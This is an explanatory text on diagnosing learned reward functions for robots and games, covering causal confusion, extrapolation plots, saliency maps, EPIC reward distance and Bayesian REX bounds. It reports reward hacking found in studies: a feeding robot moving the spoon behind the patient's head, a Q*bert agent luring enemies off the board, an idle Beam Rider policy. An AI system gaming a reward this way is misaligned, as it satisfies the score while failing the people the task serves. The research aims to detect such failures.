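This check catches a reward that has memorised its training data, but it can't distinguish between two rewards that agree on every recording. Suppose the cup has to reach a coaster, and three recordings end with the cup 20 cm short, 10 cm short and on the coaster. One reward is minus the distance to the coaster, so the final states score −20, −10 and 0. Another is the cup's position along the table, measured from the coaster and positive beyond it, which gives the same three scores. Both rank the recordings correctly. But if the arm overshoots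 by 15 cm, the first reward gives −15 and the second gives +15. A robot trained to maximise the second reward would push the cup past the coaster and eventually off the table.

Tien and colleagues found this mistake in a simulated robot that feeds a patient. For each of their main tasks, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then added noise to its actions, as in D-REX, to produce worse trajectories. They used the true reward to rank pairs of trajectories, giving up to 52,326 comparisons per task. They trained a neural-network reward on these comparisons, trained a new policy on that reward, and tested the reward on 1,770 comparisons between 60 unseen trajectories.

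| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. This happened because nearly all the training runs had approached from the front and the learned reward used the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy above the policy trained on the true reward, so the reward was at fault, not the policy's training.

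The problem does not always arise in simple tasks. For example, the true reward for the HalfCheetah runner depends mostly on forward speed, and the reward learned from 7,140 or more comparisons roughly matched it.

### Why an accurate reward can still be wrong

Tien and colleagues use the term *causal confusion* for cases where a learned reward depends on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. Some causes of this confusion did more harm than others.

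Irrelevant inputs did a lot of harm in the reaching task. Only the distance to the target and the force of the movements mattered, but the reward network also received joint angles and speeds. The more of these inputs the researchers removed, the better the policy became. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding, because the reward needed the misleading input, the difference between spoon and mouth.

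Even small amounts of noise in the preferences were harmful. A simulated judge with β = 1 gave the wrong answer in fewer than 3% of comparisons. The reward learned from these answers did at least as well on unseen comparisons as one learned from a perfect judge, but the policy trained on it did far worse. More comparisons from the noisy judge seemed to make the problem worse. In contrast, T-REX tolerated about 15% wrong pairs on the simulated hopper. The most likely explanation is that a hopper only has to move forward, while the tasks here can go wrong in more ways.

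Hidden information had the largest effect. When the feeding reward's inputs left out the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy that lacked the same information still succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward. A robot may therefore need a sensor for the laptop to learn what the person wants, even if it could carry coffee well without one.

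Larger networks didn't reliably help. In the scratching task, even clean preferences, relevant inputs and more data were not enough. The policy improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a proper scratch had occurred.

### Predicted return against judged return

The second check compares the reward's predictions with the true return, or with people's scores, for trajectories of widely varying quality. Brown and colleagues did this for T-REX with *extrapolation plots*. Each point is one trajectory, with its true return on the horizontal axis and its predicted return on the vertical axis. The points to the right of the best demonstration matter most, and they should keep rising.

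Suppose people score five runs at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the first three are the demonstrations. The learned reward assigns the five runs 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, in the same order. The correlation between the human scores and the learned reward is 1 on the demonstrations but zero across all five runs, and the best and worst runs get the same reward.

In the three Atari games where T-REX's predictions matched the true returns less well, the policies turned out very differently:

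- In *Pong*, the reward favoured long games that ended without a clear win or loss. The policy still did better than the best demonstration, since a player who keeps the game close doesn't lose badly.
- In *Hero*, the policy scored zero. Brown and colleagues put this down to poor extrapolation and to the complexity of the game, which combines a maze with several aims.
- In *Q\*bert*, the policy far outscored the demonstrations by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained.

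Anyone who looked only at the scores would have approved two of these three rewards. But the behaviour a reward leads to can earn a high score even if the reward ranks other behaviour incorrectly, and the plot suggests this happened in *Q\*bert*.

People would have to score the coffee robot's runs. Runs better than the demonstrations are the hardest to get. To produce them, a skilled person could guide the arm slowly in an easy layout, or an animator could draw a path that nobody can perform. The check can miss any kind of behaviour that is absent from the plot, and optimising a policy tends to produce such behaviour.

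### Which inputs drive the score

A *saliency map* shows how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly. For the spinning arm, Tien and colleagues found that the reward rose only a little with joint speed, but the arm spun so fast that this added up to a large reward.

The same could happen with the cup. Suppose the reward adds 0.02 points for each centimetre per second of arm speed. Speeds in the demonstrations run from 10 to 20 cm/s, so differences in speed are worth at most 0.2 points per state and hardly affect any comparison. At 200 cm/s the bonus is 4 points, which outweighs a 2-point penalty for being near the laptop. To check how much speed could matter, the slope therefore has to be multiplied by the range of speeds the robot could reach, not the range in the demonstrations.

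It also helps to ask where a slope should change sign. The reward for moving the spoon forward should turn negative once the spoon has passed the mouth, but in the learned reward it stayed almost constant.

Brown and colleagues tested image-based rewards by covering one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the predicted reward changed. In *Pong*, the predicted reward depended mainly on the ball and partly on the paddles. That looks sensible, even though this reward favoured long games. A map of these changes shows which parts of the screen affect the predicted reward but not how they affect it, so it is more useful for finding faults in a reward than for confirming that it is sound.

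### A trial policy, and a change of conditions

The fourth check is to train a policy on the reward in a simulator. This is the most direct way to find tricks that earn high reward without doing the task, because training searches for any behavior that earns high reward. Someone has to watch the runs as well as read the score, because the score alone can't distinguish a trick like the one in *Q\*bert* from skill.

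Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a trial policy can make a reward look better or worse than it is. The policy may fail because training failed, even though the reward is right. A simple test for this is to compare the reward's score for the trial policy with its score for a run known to be good. With the largest HalfCheetah dataset, the learned reward gave 191 to the policy trained on it and 816 to the policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward scored the better policy higher, but training on it had failed to find a policy that good.

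A trial policy can also succeed with a wrong reward. The mistake may appear only when the best option is unavailable, as when the box blocks the clear path past the laptop. The fifth check therefore repeats the trial in changed conditions. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of *CoinRun*, a video game that always placed its coin on the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of to collect the coin. Moving the coin shows which goal an agent learned. For the coffee robot, someone could move the laptop, block the usual path or put the coaster in the middle of the table, where there is room to overshoot, though such tests find only the kinds of failure that someone thought to test for.

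Ranking a misbehaving trial policy's runs below good ones and retraining the reward may not fix the policy. Tien and colleagues did this for 50 rounds, ranking ten new runs each time, and the policy still performed poorly, even though the test error stayed low. Penalising the policy for straying from the training data made its performance worse, because the policy exploited the penalty too.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

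Researchers who know the true reward can compare it with the learned one directly, without training a policy. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because two rewards can look different and still favour the same behaviour. One may be ten times the other. They may also differ by *potential shaping*, which adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward, where Φ assigns any number to each state and γ is the discount factor. What the robot gains on entering a state it gives back on leaving, so the best policy doesn't change.

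Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), ignores both differences. It first replaces each reward R with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where s, a and s′ are a state, an action and the next state, and the capital letters are random states and actions to average over. Any shaping cancels out. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*:

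distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

For rewards that depend only on the state, ρ is the correlation between their scores. If the coverage contains only cup positions of −20, −10 and 0 cm, the two coaster rewards give identical scores and the distance is 0. Adding positions of 10 and 20 cm, where the cup has overshot the coaster, makes the correlation zero and raises the distance to 0.71.

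Tien and colleagues saw the same reversal in the feeding task. The reward learned from noisy preferences was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect preferences on states from the training data (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but farther from it on states that the policies visited during their own training (0.164 against 0.130).

A small distance does come with a guarantee. The return lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one is at most

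16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K is the largest factor by which the best policy for either reward uses some transition more often than the coverage distribution does. With a true reward of size 1 and γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.01 guarantees a loss of at most 1.6 if K is 1, and at most 16 if K is 10. If either policy uses a transition that the coverage distribution omits, the distance doesn't limit the loss. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC can guarantee that a small distance means a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. Calculating the distance exactly also requires every transition, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) considers feasible only in small environments, so larger ones need samples.

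When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards learned by different methods, because rewards that agree with each other are more likely to be right. This inference seems reasonable only if the methods used different data.

### Sampling many rewards that fit

Rather than test one reward, a learner can keep many that fit the rankings and see whether they agree about a policy. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, do this with Bayesian reward extrapolation, or Bayesian REX:

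1. A network learns to summarise each game screen as 64 numbers, using the rankings and extra tasks such as predicting the next screen. The researchers then freeze it.
2. Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Its probability is proportional to its prior probability times the Bradley–Terry probability of all the rankings.
3. A random walk moves through the possible weights. It always accepts a step to more probable weights and sometimes accepts a step to less probable ones, so over time it visits each set of weights in proportion to its probability.
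4. To evaluate a policy, the learner calculates the policy's return under every sampled reward. The return at the fifth percentile is a lower bound with 95% confidence.

Suppose the rankings don't show whether collisions matter. A fast, clumsy run has a return of 4 under 90 of 100 sampled rewards and −6 under the other ten, which penalise collisions. A careful run has a return of 2 under all of them. The clumsy run has a higher average return, 3 compared with 2, but its lower bound is −6, while the careful run's is 2.

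The method is fast because checking a candidate requires only the stored summaries of the recordings. With 66 comparisons, it drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours of policy training for a single sample.

In *Beam Rider*, the bound helped identify a policy that did nothing. This policy had a higher average predicted return than the best ordinary policy (102.5 versus 57.6) because it kept the game running for 99,994 steps and the small rewards added up. But its lower bound was much lower (−1,557 versus 31.5). The bound worked less well in *Breakout*. The last column of the table gives the bound after the researchers added two ranked runs, one from each of the policies in the bottom two rows.

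| *Breakout* policy | True score | Average prediction | Lower bound | Bound with two more runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest partly trained | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Best partly trained | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

The first set of bounds ranked the best policy last and doing nothing above a policy that scored points. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings gave no information about whether hitting the upper bricks was good. Adding two more ranked runs corrected both errors. This is a more hopeful result than Tien and colleagues' 50 rounds of retraining, though the game was much simpler.

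The 95% holds only if the method's assumptions hold. Brown and colleagues list three: that the 64 numbers capture what matters, that the random walk has adequately explored the possible weights, and that the preferences are accurate. If the summary omits the distance to the laptop, none of the sampled rewards depend on it, and a policy that passes close to the laptop gets a reassuring bound. The bound measures disagreement among the sampled rewards, so it can't reveal a mistake they all share.

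### Why reward models need examples of bad behaviour

Most of these failures arose because the data contained too few examples of the wrong behaviour that the policy later found. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same gap affects the large reward models that now score robots from video and a written instruction. They tested three such models on recordings from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people run robots at several sites and score the results. When choosing the better of two runs, the models' choices matched people's 72 to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62% of the time for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl that the instruction said to avoid, yet all three models gave high scores.

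A common test of such models is whether the score rises steadily through a video of an expert. A model that only rewards progress passes, so this test has the same weakness as accuracy on unseen comparisons.

Tian and colleagues then gave examples of failure to one model, which prompts GPT-5 to score the frames. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding images from real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding frame-by-frame scores for a failed run improved it by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. To get those scores, they had the model rate a pair of runs ten times and kept ratings that agreed with the human preference. These results are good evidence that failures are informative, but they come from prompting a single model. The examples also came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain on a new task could be smaller.

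The large collections of robot demonstrations consist mostly of successes, according to the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). Some developers make artificial failures by cutting successful recordings short, but according to *DenseReward* (2026), these don't resemble missed grasps, collisions or dropped objects. Simulators can produce such events, but how realistic they are depends on the simulator. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) includes real failed runs in a training set of a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot.

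One objection is that collecting bad data is dangerous and a model should estimate its own uncertainty instead. Tian and colleagues reply that nobody can work out from successes alone how often a model wrongly approves a failure. The Bayesian results partly support them, since the bound caught the idle policy in *Beam Rider* without any example of idleness but needed one in *Breakout*. Another objection is that engineers should write checkable rules. This works well for rules that are easy to state, such as "never touch the laptop", but poorly for defining how close is uncomfortable.

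For a home robot, someone could record a few failures rather than a million, using an empty cup and a cardboard box in place of the laptop, and keep some of them for testing. The most useful runs look successful until the last moment, or finish the task after brushing the box. Obvious failures add little, because almost any reward already ranks them last.

The table matches the symptoms these checks reveal with their likely causes. Several causes can produce the same symptom, so trying a remedy also tests the diagnosis.

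| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree about a pair, or one judge reverses an answer | Noise | Collect several answers per pair, drop ties and compare runs that differ more |
| All demonstrations share a detour or a close pass that disappears with another control device | Limited skill | Change the device or layout, or have the person compare runs instead of performing them |
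| One feature varies widely across demonstrations and barely affects the reward | Inattention, or indifference | Ask about that feature, and lower its β in the original demonstrations |
| Accuracy on unseen comparisons is high, but the reward scores a strange trial run above a good one | A spurious feature | Remove the input if it is irrelevant, or record runs in which it no longer accompanies success |
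| The score keeps rising through a spill or collision | Too few bad examples, or a missing input | Add ranked near misses, and check that the inputs register the event |
| The trial policy fails, but the reward scores a good run higher | Poor policy training | Keep the reward and change the training |
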